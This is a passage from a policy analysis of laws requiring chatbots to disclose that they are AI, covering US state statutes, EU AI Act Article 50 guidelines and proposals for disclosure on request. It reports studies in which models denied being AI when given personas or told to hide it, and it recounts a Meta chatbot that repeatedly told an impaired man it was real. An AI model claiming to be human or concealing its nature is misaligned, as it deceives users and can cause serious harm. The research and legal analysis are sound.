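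The largest recent intervention by state officials was over a planned sale of user data, not over labels. According to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026), a coalition of 42 attorneys general opposed Character.AI's plan to auction its companion platform on 1 December. The sale was to include the private chat histories of more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. A user who saw an AI notice every three hours would have known she was confiding in software, but the notices would not have warned her that her conversations might be sold.

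Colorado has gone furthest in explaining how it will apply its law. The Chatbot Safety Act did not require rules, but the attorney general proposed some on 11 August 2026 and invited comments until 26 October. Tobey and colleagues report that the proposal explains two standards for protecting minors. Providers must take "technically feasible measures" against certain sexual content, and "reasonable measures" against responses that simulate emotional dependence or isolate the user from real-world support. The attorney general would consider whether effective safeguards were available and how well the provider tested and monitored its chatbot, fixed problems and documented this work.

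These factors suit a duty about outputs, which even a careful company will sometimes breach. A duty to display a notice needs much less interpretation, and Colorado's version needs less than most because it applies to every covered chatbot. The rules may still influence other states, since Tobey and colleagues find no comparable guidance elsewhere. A regulator in a state with a perception test could usefully copy the approach and state what evidence would show that a reasonable person is not misled, such as a test of the finished product on 200 users. No state appears to have done so.

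### Capability for scope, perception for the notice

Most recent American laws on chatbots apply a capability or function test first and a perception test second. The first test lets a company find out early whether the law covers it, and the second spares covered products from disclosure if nobody would mistake them for a person. This combination also partly addresses Oakland Privacy's doubt about whether AB 410 needs to treat all bots alike.

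Because a system must meet both conditions, the law misses misleading systems that fall outside its definition. Among 1,000 hypothetical businesses with chat services, 600 use generative AI, and 90 of those services would mislead a reasonable person. The other 400 use scripts, and the law would miss the 20 scripted services that would also mislead a reasonable person.

| Rule | Businesses that must assess perception | Notices required | Misleading services missed |
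|---|---|---|---|
| Perception only | 1,000 | 110 | 0 |
| Generative AI only | 0 | 600 | 20 |
| Generative AI, then perception | 600 | 90 | 20 |

With these numbers, the combined rule exempts 400 businesses from an assessment and leaves 20 misleading services without a notice. That trade-off is worthwhile if scripted bots rarely mislead anyone, but not if many scripts use photographs and human names. Because 600 businesses must still judge what their customers believe, the combined rule only partly solves the problem a capability trigger is meant to address. A legislature could do better by exempting only scripted systems with no human name, face or voice, which an operator can check without a survey.

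Definitions based on a chatbot's function fit less well with a perception test. The companion laws cover chatbots because users may grow attached to them, but most of those users know they are talking to a chatbot. In California, the test therefore removes the notice requirement for adults in nearly all the cases that concerned legislators. If legislators instead wanted the notice to correct users who mistake a chatbot for a person, the definition covers products where that mistake is probably uncommon.

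### Evidence that nobody has collected

Nobody seems to have checked systematically whether companies comply. Researchers could do so without much difficulty by opening accounts with the fifty most popular companion apps from addresses in different states, recording whether and when each notice appears, and repeating this every few months. Without such an audit, nobody can say whether operators in New York have followed the three-hour schedule since November 2025.

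Official reporting will not fill the gap. Perkins Coie explains that, from 1 July 2027, operators covered by SB 243 must report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will publish the information. They must report how many crisis referrals they issued and how they respond to suicidal users, but need not report how many users saw an AI notice, how many had thought the chatbot was human before seeing it, or how many complained that there was no notice.

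Oregon and Washington offer the best chance to test the two disclosure triggers. They are neighbours, both laws take effect in 2027, and both let users sue. Washington requires the notice on every covered chatbot, while Oregon requires it only if a reasonable person would be misled. Researchers could compare what the same apps display in each state and ask users what they believed about the chatbot, how many hours they spent using it, and whether the reminders made them feel better or worse.

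The comparison has two weaknesses. Washington's definition covers chatbots *able* to sustain a relationship and Oregon's covers those *designed* to simulate one, so the laws differ in scope as well as in what triggers disclosure. Operators may also ship one nationwide version that satisfies the strictest state, so users in both states would see the same disclosures. That would still be informative, because it would mean Oregon's perception test had barely reduced operators' disclosure burden.

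## Article 50 of the EU AI Act

Like most recent American laws, Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act tests the system first and user perception second, but it makes disclosure the default for every system that passes the first test. If a system counts as AI and is meant to interact directly with people, its provider must design it so that those people learn they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The provider is the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. A software firm that sells one support bot to 400 shops is therefore responsible for meeting this requirement for all of them.

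The exception's scope depends largely on the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026). The Commission approved the text on 20 July 2026, 13 days before the rule began to apply, and its official page, last updated on 5 November, lists the guidelines as adopted. They are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the Act means. But in *AI Act Articles 50(1) and 50(2) Transparency Obligations* (2026), a commentary on the draft, the law firm William Fry expected national authorities to follow the guidelines closely and to have to justify any departure.

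### Which systems the rule covers

The Act defines an AI system, roughly, as one that infers from its input how to produce its output. The European Commission excludes simple automatic responses, such as out-of-office emails and rule-based quick replies. The support bot whose trained model chooses among 5,000 staff-written answers is probably an AI system under the Act, because the model infers which answer to send, but Utah's definition probably excludes it.

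The system must also be capable of a two-way exchange. One question and one reply are enough, and the system may speak first. Chatbots, voice assistants, robots and social media bots qualify, but spam filters, translation tools, code auto-completion and searches that only retrieve existing content do not. The rule also excludes software that deals only with other software, so it would not cover Walsh's example of two bots negotiating over a car.

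Two exclusions depend on what a system is used for, not on its capability or on user perception. Researchers may run a system without a notice to test whether people can tell it from a human, but only if the system serves no other purpose. A retailer running this test in its working support chat would probably have to show the notice, which would defeat the test. Systems that the law authorises for detecting or investigating crime, such as an undercover AI agent, are also exempt. In its May draft, the European Commission (2026) suggested that this exemption might extend to private firms such as banks, but the final text mentions only public authorities.

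### The average member of the audience

A provider that wants to omit the notice has to show that it is obvious to people that they are interacting with an AI. Under the guidelines, the provider first identifies everyone who is reasonably likely to use the system, which may be a wider group than its intended users. It then considers how well-informed, observant and circumspect the average member of that group is. The average is lower if the group is likely to include children, older people or people with disabilities, and may be higher if only specialists can use the system. Digital literacy, language and culture also matter.

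Suppose a bank builds an assistant for mortgage brokers and later puts it on its public website. The software has not changed, but the average user is no longer a broker, and the bank has to repeat the assessment for an audience that includes first-time buyers and pensioners.

The European Commission goes further in its guidelines and denies providers the exception entirely when a system is open to the public and that public includes vulnerable people to whom the AI is less obvious. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chat window has 1,000 users, and that 2% of the 950 ordinary users and 30% of the 50 users over 80 mistake it for a person. That is 34 users, or 3.4%, which an American court might well consider too few to be a significant minority. Under the guidelines, the provider would still have to notify everyone because of the 50 older users.

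This is also stricter than the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, which applies a vulnerable group's perspective to a practice only where the practice is likely to affect that group alone.

### How little doubt may remain

The European Commission wants authorities to interpret the exception restrictively because it takes away people's right to be informed. It also argues that humanlike AI systems and anonymous online contact make it increasingly hard for people to know whether they are dealing with AI. It therefore wants the exception to apply only where there is "almost no doubt left" for an average person in the foreseeable audience. The May draft contained neither this phrase nor the instruction to read the exception restrictively.

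The Commission also rejects the argument that disclosure is unnecessary because people generally know chatbots exist, which companies could otherwise make with more force every year. It reasons that people who know this may still not recognise a chatbot when they meet one. The American deception standard could require fewer notices as bots become common, but the EU duty would shrink only if people became better at recognising particular bots, and the Commission thinks they are becoming worse.

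The evidence on mistaken identity supports the Commission for telephone calls and private messages. The support is weaker for chat windows that people open themselves, since 98% of participants recognised an unlabelled chatbot in the experiment run days before the rule took effect. But those participants were adults who take online surveys, and a company could not safely assume that everyone who visits its website would recognise one too.

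The Commission's examples of obvious AI are:

- code assistants that only professional developers can use
- assistants for trained employees who know that they are using AI
- diagnostic tools for trained health professionals
- AI built into a home appliance that only helps to run the appliance
- computer-controlled characters in a single-player game, if their nature is obvious to every player

Article 50 requires disclosure when the AI is not obvious, as with helpdesk chatbots whose replies users may take for a person's, lifelike avatars in virtual reality, and a robotic pet that looks and behaves much like a real animal. Nobody would mistake the pet for a human, so a law like Maine's, which protects people who think they are dealing with a human, would not cover it.

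The draft's game example was much looser and exempted interactions with any AI-driven character in a video game. A lawyer who advises games companies argues in Chambers' *Same NPC, different rules* that the duty depends partly on who actually plays the game. A studio that markets a game to adults but knows that many ten-year-olds play it would have to consider whether those children understand that the characters are AI-driven.

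The appliance example is harder to reconcile with the rest, because children and people with dementia live in homes with appliances. It makes sense only if the exception can still apply to a system the public uses, provided that it is obvious to vulnerable users too that they are dealing with an AI. On that reading, an oven that answers questions about roasting times needs no notice, but a general assistant in a kitchen speaker probably does.

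### Agents that meet other people

An AI agent, which carries out tasks such as booking or buying for its user, may deal with people its provider did not anticipate. Under the European Commission guidelines, agents must disclose that they are artificial and on whose behalf they are acting. If a provider cannot tell in advance whether its agent will interact with a person, it must build the agent to identify itself whenever such an interaction is reasonably likely, including with someone responding on behalf of a company.

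Under the draft, providers only had to instruct such agents to identify themselves. The final text also requires providers to build disclosure into the agent's architecture. This matters because a language model may not follow its instructions. For example, a phone agent could play a fixed opening sentence before the language model produces any words.

The provider has to predict only whether its system is likely to interact with a person, not what that person will believe. For agents, the EU rule therefore works much like a capability trigger, and it provides the certainty that supporters of such triggers want.

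The requirement to name the user appears in none of the American laws described so far. It is harmless when an agent books a table, since the restaurant needs a name anyway. It is less obviously harmless when someone who would have phoned anonymously uses an agent to ask a clinic about HIV tests or a charity about debt. The guidelines mention no exception for anonymous enquiries.

An agent must also identify itself to its own user at every new interaction and at key steps, such as when it asks for authorisation. This is meant to keep users aware of what the agent is doing for them, including when it relies on another AI system's output. But users learn nothing new from a reminder that the agent is AI. A message stating what the agent is about to buy and whose figures it relied on would probably do this better.

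### When one notice is not enough

According to the European Commission's guidelines, a provider usually needs to give only one prominent notice before a person's first interaction with the system. But elsewhere the guidelines set the minimum at one notice at the start of each session, so it is safer to repeat the notice when a customer returns the next day.

The notice has to appear where the interaction takes place. A phone agent must say that it is AI, because a tone alone is not enough. A line in the terms of service is not enough in the EU, though it may satisfy South Korea's rule. Calling the bot an "assistant" is also not enough, nor is a general statement that a website uses AI or a message such as "this system uses LLMs", which many people would not understand.

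The Commission expects periodic reminders in riskier contexts. These include systems that interact with vulnerable people, long conversations in which users may be distressed, and companions to which users may become attached. They also include financial, legal and health advice, and complaints handling, which could cover a large share of ordinary customer service.

Software trade associations had asked for objective criteria. BSA's *Joint Industry Statement* (2026), which three other associations signed, objected in July that the draft did not define "sustained or emotionally sensitive" interactions. The final text gives more examples but does not specify a number of minutes or messages. New York's three-hour interval may be arbitrary, but an operator can program it. An EU provider has to choose an interval and defend it later, with very little research to draw on about whether reminders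 help.

### The six cases

| Case | AI system interacting directly? | Obvious? | Notice required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Anna | No | Does not matter | No |
| 2. Keyword bot | Probably not | Does not matter | Probably not |
| 3. Call to the dentist | Yes | No | Yes, including who the agent is acting for |
| 4. Code assistant | Yes | Yes | No |
| 5. Labelled companion | Yes | Not if the public can use it | Yes, probably with reminders |
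| 6. Reviewed email | No, the employee is the sender | Does not matter | No |

The Act handles the call to the dentist much better than the American statutes do. It protects any natural person who interacts with the system, so the receptionist is covered despite being neither a consumer nor the agent's user. It also places the duty on the company that built the agent, whereas AB 410 would have placed it on the patient.

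The code assistant is exempt only because access is limited to professional developers. Many similar products are sold to anyone, including teenagers learning to program. To keep the exemption, their makers would have to check who their customers are, which costs far more than adding a one-line disclosure.

The companion's existing label probably counts as the first notice. The reminders are meant to address the risk of attachment, but this user is attached to a companion she already knows is a machine. The EU rule therefore has the same weakness as New York's.

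### Scripts that mislead

Article 50 does not require a notice for Anna or the keyword bot, however many customers mistake them for humans, because the obviousness test never applies to them. The same is true of a scripted dating bot like JDI's Virtual Cupids.

Other EU law still applies to such bots. The European Commission points to two directives, neither of which depends on how the software works. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits misleading actions and omissions about the main characteristics of a product or service. The Consumer Rights Directive requires traders to describe those characteristics clearly before a customer is bound by a contract.

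These laws would very probably apply to the dating site, since its subscribers pay for messages from real people. They fit Anna much less well, because who worded an answer about delivery is unlikely to count as a main characteristic of a sofa. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive also covers only dealings between businesses and consumers, so it would not protect a receptionist who answers a scripted call or a voter who argues with a scripted account.

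Consumer law can require more disclosure than Article 50 does. The use of AI in an AI companion may be an essential characteristic that the seller must disclose before someone subscribes, even if this is obvious.

### Objections

Companies raised most of their objections while the guidelines were still in draft. ACT, an association of app developers, argues in its *Stakeholder consultation on the draft Guidelines* (2026) that European consumers widely understand that customer service uses conversational AI. It wanted the Commission to accept a "help bot" window with an initial AI disclosure as more than sufficient, and feared that repeated notices would irritate users without informing them. The final text rejects the inference from general awareness. But ACT had already accepted an initial disclosure, so its remaining dispute with the Commission is mostly about repetition, and the evidence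 gives it a reasonable case on that point.

A broader complaint is that the guidelines require disclosure where nobody is likely to be deceived. In *Concerns disproportionate broad scope AI Act Guidelines on transparency* (2026), the retailers' association EuroCommerce supports transparency where AI content is deceptive but objects to the guidelines' scope. In their July statement, the software associations similarly argue that disclosure of deepfakes should depend on the actual risk of deception and that blanket labels tire users. DIHK, the German chambers of commerce, asks in *Transparency obligations under Article 50 AI regulation should be user-friendly* for thresholds below which the duties would not apply. After BSA (2026) asked for exemptions for some business and professional uses, the Commission added trained employees' internal assistants to its list of obvious AI, but it became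 stricter about products open to the public.

Others object that the test is hard to apply. The lawyer Nils Rauer told the law firm Pinsent Masons that the draft was a useful guide for lawyers but of limited practical value to non-specialists, citing the assessment of obviousness as an example. AFME, on behalf of banks, asks in its *Consultation Response* (2026) what happens when a voice assistant sounds like a robot at first and later becomes more human. The final guidelines don't address that case directly. But they make providers responsible throughout a system's life, so a bank that relied on the robotic voice to make the AI obvious would presumably have to add a notice once the voice sounded more human.

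Stricter wording has partly resolved Rauer's objection, because a small company no longer has to know much consumer law to conclude that its public chatbot needs a notice.

### What remains of the perception test

The strict reading would require disclosure for nearly all AI systems that the public can use. A provider could still argue that its product is obviously AI to everyone, including children and people with dementia. That argument might succeed for the oven, but it would fail for almost any general chatbot. The perception test still matters for workplace tools, professional software and some games, where a notice would also be least useful.

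This is defensible because a notice imposes little burden. If a single line of text imposes a burden of about a tenth of a unit per user, as in the earlier calculation, a notice is worthwhile even where fewer than 1% of users would otherwise be mistaken. Excluding vulnerable users' mistakes from the average would save companies very little. The same argument does not justify frequent reminders, which burden users more and correct fewer mistakes.

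The legal basis is less secure. Article 50(1) refers to a person who is "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect", and a provider could argue in court that the Commission has replaced this person with the user who is easiest to confuse. The Commission can reply that, under the Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, providers should take vulnerable groups into account, and that the recitals are meant to prevent over-reliance as well as deception. It is unclear which argument would win.

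Because the exception is so narrow, whether a chatbot needs a notice now depends mostly on whether it meets the Act's definition of an AI system. This makes the gap for scripted chatbots more serious. A shop whose chatbot runs on a language model and has a robot icon must give a notice that few customers need, while a competitor can put a woman's photograph on a scripted chatbot and give no notice. The Commission could not close this gap through guidelines because the Act covers only AI systems.

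### Enforcement so far

National market surveillance authorities, which also police product safety, enforce the rule. The Commission's AI Office enforces it where one company supplies both the system and the general-purpose model behind it. Anyone may complain, and authorities can also act on their own initiative. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. The maximum is therefore €60 million for a company with a turnover of €2 billion and €120,000 for one with €4 million.

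Unlike a Californian prosecutor under SB 1001, an authority enforcing Article 50 does not need to prove intent, a sale or a false statement. It can open the chat, look for the notice and, if there is none, ask the provider to show that it was obvious users were dealing with an AI. Because the provider must supply the evidence about what people would believe, the authority also avoids the problem that defeated the FTC's Alaskan craft case.

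Denmark had not yet designated a national supervisor four days after the rule took effect, according to the Danish newspaper report *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (B.T., 2026). The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* acknowledges that enforcement depends on member states designating authorities and giving them enough resources. It also announces an online tool for complaints.

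No authority appears to have published a decision or a fine under Article 50(1) in the rule's first four months, but that is too short a time to infer much. Authorities will probably find few breaches through complaints alone, because a customer who mistook a bot for a person has no reason to complain, and people often remember labels that never appeared. Authorities would learn more by opening chats and making calls themselves.

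## Answering when asked, and bans on claiming to be human

A duty to answer truthfully when asked and a ban on claiming to be human might avoid part of the dispute over what should trigger disclosure. Neither rule requires anyone to predict what an audience will believe, and "I'm a real person" is false whether a script or a language model produced it.

Gausen and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, argue for the on-request rule, which they call "disclosure by design". They want developers to build the truthful answer into the model, because a model that reliably disclosed that it was an AI when asked would do so in every product built on it. A label depends on whoever builds the finished product. A fraudster will leave it out, an honest firm may forget to carry it over to its phone line, and a caller has no screen to read. Watermarks, which are hidden signals in synthetic speech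 or text, can help someone check a recording afterwards, but detecting them during a live call remains unsolved.

The rule also lets users stay absorbed in a story and check what they are talking to whenever they like. Gausen and colleagues want labels as well, because labels help people who never think to ask.

### Which questions count

Gausen and colleagues distinguish what a system is from the role it plays. Being an AI is a fact about the system, so it must answer "Are you a human?" truthfully. Girlfriend, starship captain and maths tutor are roles that an AI can perform. A chatbot that says yes to "Are you my girlfriend?" has not denied being an AI, so the rule does not require it to disclose that it is one.

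They treat "Are you a woman?" the same way, which seems more doubtful. Answering yes may be harmless in a role-play the user started, but someone who asks a stranger on a dating app and is told yes will conclude that the stranger is human. They also require no disclosure in reply to "What was your childhood like?", although a model that describes growing up in Leeds implies that it is a person.

If a user asks in the middle of a role-play, "still an AI, right?", the chatbot must step out of the role and say yes, though it can offer to carry on afterwards. It must also say yes when asked whether it is an AI, even if the user has insisted that it is a woman and ordered it to say it is human.

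Gausen and colleagues considered a fixed code phrase such as "AI alert", which would be easier to build. They rejected it because it would protect only people who had heard of it, work worse for those who don't speak English, and show fraudsters exactly which input to train a model to ignore.

### How models answered

Gausen and colleagues tested six models in text: GPT-4o, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek V3, Kimi K2, Qwen3 and EVI, from the company Hume. They also tested GPT-4o and EVI by voice. They asked each model 20 phrasings of the question under 35 sets of instructions and repeated every combination ten times, which gave 7,000 answers per model in text. For voice they also varied the speaker, which gave 42,000.

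There were four kinds of instructions. The first told the model only that it was a helpful assistant, and the second gave it a persona, such as a 20-year-old man called Tom. The third added that the model must never break character, and the fourth that it must never say it is an AI. Only a clear statement that it was an AI counted as disclosure, so evasions and lies both counted as failures.

The table shows the text results beside those of *RealityTest*, the institute's follow-up. *RealityTest* tested its six best-performing models, three in text and three in speech, with a similar series of instructions.

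| Instruction | Gausen and colleagues, six text models | *RealityTest*, best six models |
|---|---|---|
| None, or plain assistant | Near 100% for most | 75% to 91% |
| Persona or role | Under 50% for most | 52% to 78% |
| Stay in character | Lower still | Lower still |
| Do not say you are an AI | Below 1.5% for all | 3% to 27% |

The persona result worries Gausen and colleagues because a company that gives its support bot a name and a personality may unintentionally suppress disclosure. Longer persona descriptions, of about 200 words, mostly lowered the disclosure rate further. But "You are a man called Tom" is close to an instruction to be human, and a model that answers in character may be following that instruction. The test also cannot distinguish a user who wrote the persona for fun from a business that wrote it to sell products, because the model receives the same words in both cases.

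The last row is the bigger problem for their argument that an operator can remove a label but not a model's own behaviour, because one added sentence removed the behaviour almost completely. They also tried starting every set of instructions with an order to always disclose being an AI when asked, but models that were also told to hide it disclosed less than 25% of the time, and often never.

Gausen and colleagues acknowledge this and take it as a reason to train models differently. Developers could reward honest answers about identity during training, or train models to resist instructions to hide it. They could also add a filter that detects the question and supplies the answer. Developers already use these methods to stop models producing harmful content, so the proposal is realistic for companies that keep control of their models. It would work much less well for models whose weights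 anyone can download, because a fraudster running one can delete the filter and, with more effort, retrain the model.

### Newer models

The first study asked single, machine-generated questions in English of models that are now old. *RealityTest* tested 17 text models and 6 speech models in five languages, with questions from real people, and graded more than 1.7 million answers. Each model had a role, such as a bank's customer service agent, but no instruction about disclosure. The main analysis used only direct questions such as "Are you a bot?".

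Text models disclosed that they were AI in 8% to 92% of cases, and speech models in 10% to 57%. Some companies improved, with OpenAI's rate rising from 13% for GPT-4o to 86% for the later GPT-5.1. But newer models did not always disclose more often. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 92%, while its later and larger Claude Opus 4.6 reached 66%. All of Google's models had among the lowest rates. When given no role, Opus 4.6 disclosed nearly 90% of the time, but a single sentence telling it to hide that it was an AI cut this to below 5%.

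The wording of the question explained more of the variation in disclosure than the choice of model did (26% against 18% in text, and 37% against 10% in speech). Even Haiku 4.5 disclosed less than half the time for a substantial number of phrasings. So a regulator who asks a chatbot one question and gets a true answer has learned little about how it will answer customers who word the question differently. Models also disclosed much less often in roles drawn from scams and fake dating profiles than in customer service roles, although their instructions did not mention disclosure.

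After 20 turns, the same model might disclose that it is an AI much more often, much less often or about as often as before, depending on the subject. OpenAI's speech models, however, disclosed less often as conversations went on. Neither study includes models released since the summer of 2026, and there seem to be no published results for those models on the same questions.

### People who do not ask

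*RealityTest* also showed 784 people in 49 countries the end of a conversation and asked what they would say next to find out whether they were talking to an AI. Only 30.9% of the replies were direct questions about this. Another 18.0% were questions about the other party's life ("Are you married?"), 10.7% were requests for something a machine might not be able to do, such as a video call, and 3.2% were tricks, such as an order to ignore all previous instructions. The remaining 37.3% contained no clear attempt to find out. Some of these people had misunderstood the task, but many would have checked the story elsewhere or ended the conversation, which may protect them better than an answer would.

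In the deception scenarios, people asked least often whether they were talking to an AI. The researchers suggest that on a dating app the question might offend a real match. This is a problem for a duty to disclose only on request, because the duty works worst where mistaking an AI for a human does the most harm.

Suppose a fraudster's bot courts 1,000 people and 300 of them come to suspect it. If 31% of those 300 ask whether it is an AI, which is probably too high for this setting, 93 people ask. A model that always told the truth would warn all 93. If the fraudster tells the model to hide what it is, and it then discloses 5% of the time, about 5 people get a true answer. The 700 who never suspected anything get no help in either case. Gausen and colleagues concede that disclosure on request cannot directly help people who never think to ask, giving the example of callers who use a cloned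 voice to pose as a kidnapped relative.

The duty seems to work much better for ordinary services. If an AI agent phones a receptionist to book an appointment, she can ask whether she is talking to a person, and a truthful model would tell her even though she is neither its user nor a consumer. A customer who can't tell who is answering her can find out in one message, while a perception trigger may leave her without a notice. The duty can't apply to Anna, the help window with buttons and fixed answers, because nobody can type a question to it.

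An answer can also mislead when nobody has asked about identity. Diep (2025), in *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, gave 16 open-weight models professional roles and asked how they had acquired their expertise. The models acknowledged being an AI in at least 99.8% of answers without a professional role, but in only 36.2% with one, ranging from 60.1% as a financial adviser to 24.0% as a neurosurgeon. Some described a medical school and a surgical residency. A patient who hears about the residency has very good reason to think she is talking to a surgeon, but the rule proposed by Gausen and colleagues probably doesn't require disclosure here, because a question about expertise only implies a human past.

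Diep raised disclosure from 22.7% to 66.6% by adding "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" to the neurosurgeon persona's instructions. A general instruction to put honesty first raised it only to 26.2%. Persona prompts therefore seem to suppress an answer that the models are able to give, and an operator who wants to comply can restore much of the lost disclosure by adding one sentence.

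### What developers ask of their own models

A duty that depends on how models behave relies heavily on the companies that train them. Two of the largest publish documents describing how their models should behave. OpenAI has its Model Spec, and Anthropic has a constitution for its Claude models.

OpenAI announced the current version of its Model Spec in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* in October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, lists honesty and transparency among the Spec's five core values and finds its ranking of instructions essentially unchanged. That ranking affects role-play, because a user can explicitly override principles at "user level", while some other principles hold whatever anyone says. The 2025 version put its rule against lying at user level, so a user could ask for a fiction and get one, and the current version probably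 works much the same way. However, the ranking puts a business's instructions above its customers', so a user-level rule seems to protect a customer less well against a persona that the business wrote.

In the earlier version of its *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI also wanted its models to consider who might be asking. The approved reply to "Is the tooth fairy real?" is a gentle hedge, because a child may be listening. If the question were "Are you human?", the AI Security Institute's tests would count the same kind of hedge as a failure.

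Under Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, a business that deploys Claude can give it another name and personality, but Claude should not deny being an AI to someone who asks directly and sincerely, even if the business wants it to. The word "sincerely" allows for role-play. The constitution's honesty rules apply to sincere statements, so a role-play that the user has set up does not count as lying.

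*RealityTest* suggests that Claude does not yet reliably follow the written rule, since Claude Opus 4.6 mostly failed to disclose that it was an AI once its instructions forbade it. The model may have taken some of the questions as part of a fiction, in which case the constitution would allow its answer. But a customer gets the same answer whether the model misjudged her sincerity or ignored the rule. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's reliance on rules with Anthropic's emphasis on character, and a rule seems better suited to a question that should nearly always have the same answer.

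### The laws

Utah has the clearest on-request duty, but it applies only when the request is "clear and unambiguous." On the *RealityTest* figures, only about three in ten attempts to find out whether one is talking to an AI would plainly qualify. "Are you married?" almost certainly would not, although the person asking wants to know the same thing. The condition is fair to operators, who cannot treat every personal question as a legal demand. A legislature could still widen it a little, to cover any message that a reasonable operator would understand as an attempt to find out. The EU guidelines go further and also expect a notice when a user's messages show confusion.

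A ban on claiming to be human does not depend on the user's wording, so it covers a chatbot's invented surgical residency, at least if a court accepts that describing one amounts to claiming to be human. Tobey and colleagues report that Washington requires providers to stop companion chatbots from expressly representing themselves as human to any user, while several other states require this only for minors. The word "expressly" makes the ban easier to apply but probably excludes the residency, the invented Leeds childhood and a reply such as "I'm as real as you are".

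Several of the companion laws and at least eight state laws on mental health bots fill part of that gap by forbidding chatbots to present themselves as mental health professionals. Colorado extends the prohibition to other licensed professions, including health care providers, dietitians and attorneys. These rules cover a chatbot that claims to be a neurosurgeon, but not one that claims to have a husband and two children.

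California's AB 1609 forbids a large business to "represent" that its customer service chatbot is human. The ban is not limited to express claims, so it might cover Anna's photograph if she ran on AI and her shop were large enough. But whether a photograph represents a chatbot as human depends on how customers read it, so the ban would still rely on the perception test it was supposed to avoid. AB 1609 doesn't require disclosure on request either, so dodging the question is not in itself a violation.

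The text of AB 1609 published by CalMatters also treats mistakes strictly. A business that follows commercially reasonable standards satisfies its duty to make a good-faith effort to connect customers to staff, but following those standards does not satisfy the ban on claiming to be human. The law excuses failures caused by unforeseen circumstances beyond the business's reasonable control. Businesses will find it hard to use that excuse for false claims to be human, because published tests have shown how readily models make them when playing a role.

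This strictness could be expensive. Suppose 100,000 customers a year ask a retailer's chatbot whether it is a person, and it wrongly says yes 1% of the time. If a court counted each of the 1,000 false answers as a violation, the maximum penalty would be $5,000 for the first and $10,000 for each of the others, or just under $10 million. Courts may well count violations differently, but the risk gives large companies a strong reason to put a fixed filter in front of the model. The evidence on instructions suggests they should do this anyway.

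### A label and a contrary claim

A case Reuters reported in August 2025 shows why a ban on claiming to be human may matter more than a notice. Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man in New Jersey whose thinking had been impaired since a stroke, was chatting on Facebook Messenger with "Big sis Billie", a Meta chatbot. The conversation carried a notice that the messages were AI-generated, but the chatbot repeatedly told him it was real, flirted with him and gave him an address in New York where they could meet. He fell while hurrying to catch a train there and died three days later.

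Reuters also obtained Meta's internal chatbot standards and found no restrictions on bots claiming to be real people or proposing to meet users.

Capability and origin triggers would both have covered Billie, but they would have required roughly the notice that was already there. A reasonable-person test might have required less, because an ordinary adult who had read the notice would probably have known what Billie was. Regulators could have argued that a notice no longer counts as clear once the chatbot contradicts it. A ban on claiming to be human makes that argument unnecessary because it applies to the false statement itself, whether or not the user asked and whatever an ordinary adult would have believed. Bans limited to minors would not have helped him, and AB 1609 would not have applied because Billie was not a customer service chatbot. Washington's ban, which takes effect in January,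 appears to cover this kind of claim.

This is only one case, and the man, who had a cognitive impairment, might have set out even if the chatbot had told the truth about itself and still invited him. Preventing the invitation would have required a different rule. But the case shows that someone may believe a chatbot's lie despite a correct label.

### Role-play that the user has asked for

A ban on claiming to be human that covers every user also covers those who want a chatbot to play a human character. This hardly matters to a tenant who asks a chatbot to play her landlord so that she can rehearse an argument, since she has no reason to ask whether he is a person. It matters more to a novelist writing a scene in which a detective demands to know whether a suspect is human or an android, because the question is part of the plot. Gausen and colleagues would have the chatbot answer truthfully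 and then offer to continue, which would interrupt the scene. Anthropic's test of whether the question is sincere would let the chatbot lie in character as the suspect.

The novelist has a real interest, and Anthropic's test seems better for a story that an adult has written herself. The choice of test should depend on who set up the fiction. A tenant who invents a landlord knows that he is invented, but Meta created Billie's persona, and Wongbandue never asked for one. The difficult cases are in between, such as a companion app where the user picks a "girlfriend" from characters the company wrote. The user has chosen a fiction, but the company has decided what the character will say about itself and may earn more if the user forgets that the character is fictional.

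Consent to role-play can also become outdated. Some people in the chat logs of delusional spirals came to believe things about the chatbot that they presumably did not believe on the first day, so permission given that day is poor evidence of consent six months later. An exception could therefore last only until the user asks in a way that seems to come from outside the story. The model will sometimes misjudge this, but breaking character needlessly only spoils a scene for a moment, while staying in character leaves someone who really wants to know with a false belief. So when in doubt, the model should probably answer truthfully.

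Neither rule covers a chatbot that admits to being an AI and says it loves the user. In nearly all of those logs, the chatbot represented itself as sentient, which it could have done without claiming to be human. A legislature that wanted to restrict such claims would need a separate rule, which would raise the question of what a chatbot may truthfully say about its own feelings.
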